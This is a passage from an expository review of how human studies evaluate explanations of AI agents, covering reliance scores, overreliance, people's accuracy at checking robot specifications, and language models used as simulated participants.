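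Asking people to think aloud can also change the result. When Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people talk through their decisions, 8 preferred the similar plates, as people in the prediction experiment had. The researchers suspect that talking made them pay more attention to the explanations. However, the group was small and mostly graduate students, who may have had different preferences anyway. Studies in which people think aloud while watching or playing with an agent still call for caution, since participants may be reasoning more carefully than ordinary users would.

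### Measuring reliance

Calibrated trust has a direct behavioural measure, which is how much more often people accept good advice than bad:

reliance score = share of correct advice accepted − share of wrong advice accepted

The food decisions had only two possible answers, so a wrong answer meant that the person had rejected the AI's advice when it was right or accepted it when it was wrong. With similar plates, people accepted 78 per cent of the correct advice and 37 per cent of the wrong advice, a difference of 41 percentage points. With ingredient lists, they accepted 81 and 52 per cent, a difference of 29 points. The difference would be zero for someone who accepted all the advice or rejected all of it.

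Overall accuracy can hide this. People with explanations did best, getting 74 per cent of their decisions right, compared with 68 per cent for people who saw only the recommendations and 46 per cent for people without the AI. But someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75 per cent.

Explanations can also make people rely on an AI too much. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's decisions, including wrong ones. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure an explanation's *actionability*, which is its ability to affect what people do. Their argument has a gap, because an explanation that persuades people to accept bad advice also affects what they do. Researchers therefore need to check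 that the change is for the better.

### Checking a robot's rules

Before a robot starts work, someone may have to approve the rules that will govern it. Engineers sometimes write these rules as *formal specifications*, precise logical statements about what must always or eventually happen, and some programs learn such specifications from data. Many researchers say people can read them. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers that made this claim, none of which had tested it with people other than their own authors.

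Ho Chit Siu, who also led the Hanabi study, and colleagues then tested 62 people. In a grid version of capture the flag, the blue team had to avoid the red players, reach a flag and bring it home. Participants read a specification and decided whether every plan that obeyed it would win. If not, they said whether no plan could obey it or some plan that obeyed it could lose.

Suppose a specification is "always stay away from red players, and eventually reach the flag". It is invalid because a plan in which blue reaches the flag and stops there obeys both rules but doesn't win. A winning plan that obeys both rules is also easy to imagine, so a reader who stops after finding one will approve the specification.

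Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants did stop there. People usually recognised the valid specifications but were more often wrong than right about those that allowed blue to lose. Overall, they answered correctly 45 per cent of the time. Picking one of the three answers at random would have scored 33 per cent on average, and always answering "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent, because half of the specifications were valid.

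The participants' opinions were again a poor guide to their accuracy. They tended to prefer specifications written in English to formulas and decision trees, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy. They were only very slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The 13 people who knew formal methods well were very confident whether they were right or wrong, although participants more familiar with the subject did tend to score somewhat higher.

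These specifications set limits on a robot's plans and did not come from a trained policy, and most participants had never seen this kind of logic. The result still suggests caution about learned policies written in readable form, because someone can understand every line of a rule and miss what it permits. It also shows why a safety test should report accuracy separately for faulty and sound cases, since an average can make people look competent even when they approve nearly everything.

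### Language models as participants

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried using language models instead. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024) repeated an earlier user study with models as participants, which rated how helpful explanations were, made predictions and stated their confidence. *ConSim* (2025), which also uses simulated users, cites that study as evidence that conclusions from simulated users tend to correlate with those from people. But it says that simulated users don't replace studies with real humans.

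One method in the 2024 study was to run each model several times and average its answers. This makes the results more stable but can't reproduce the differences between people. A significance test that counts a hundred runs of one model as a hundred independent participants will also greatly overstate the strength of the evidence.

Other researchers have tested whether language models can understand reinforcement learning agents. In *Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave four models the recent history of agents in seven simulated tasks and asked them to predict the next action. In a task about driving a car out of a valley, the models were right more than 75 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. They did worse on harder tasks, such as moving a block with a robot arm.

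These scores also need to be corrected for guessing. The car has to push in one direction for many steps to build up speed, so a rule that repeats the car's last action might also score well. Lu and colleagues used models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Today's models are far more capable, so the low scores on hard tasks are out of date.

However, better language models may not simulate participants more accurately. A simulated participant is useful only if it makes the mistakes people make. Many people struggled with the 24 reward bars in Anderson and colleagues' strategy game, but a language model that can easily compare 24 numbers would make the same display look like an excellent explanation. To check for this, researchers would have to compare the errors models and people make on the same questions, as well as their average scores.

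A more recent study also gives reasons for caution about simulated participants. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people who tested programs for learning a person's preferred writing style. The model's text and judgements showed signs of bias and a lack of depth, which kept it from simulating people accurately. Gröner and Chiou present their work as an analysis of the difficulties, not a verdict on simulated participants. The study also used an old model and did not involve explanations of an agent.

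*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) examines whether language models can help with a more limited task, sorting through many draft explanations and picking a few to test with people. A mistake at that stage might discard a good explanation, but it wouldn't lead anyone to claim that users understand a system when they don't.

### Matching the measure to the purpose

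No single score suits every use of an agent, so researchers should start from what people will have to do with it.

| What researchers want to know | Suitable measure | What to report or check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Can people foresee the agent's next move? | Next-action prediction | Gain over the commonest answer and over a group without explanations |
| Do people know what it is trying to achieve? | Goal prediction | Whether the agent really learned that goal |
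| Can people follow a long task? | Subgoal prediction | How well independent judges agree on the subgoals |
| Do people know what would change its behaviour? | Counterfactual questions | The result of running the policy in the changed situation |
| Can people find faults before the agent is used? | Approving or rejecting policies or rules | Accuracy for faulty and sound cases separately |
| Do people know when to rely on it? | Accepting advice or taking control | Acceptance of correct and wrong advice separately |
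| Do people work well with it? | Team score and number of conflicts | Results for the same agent without explanations |
| What do people believe about it? | Open descriptions | Agreement between independent markers |
| Will people want to use it? | Ratings of satisfaction and preference | Whether people go on using it |
| How demanding is an explanation? | Workload ratings and response time | Accuracy, in case people gave up |
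| Which draft explanations deserve a full test? | Screening by a language model | A later test of the best drafts with people |
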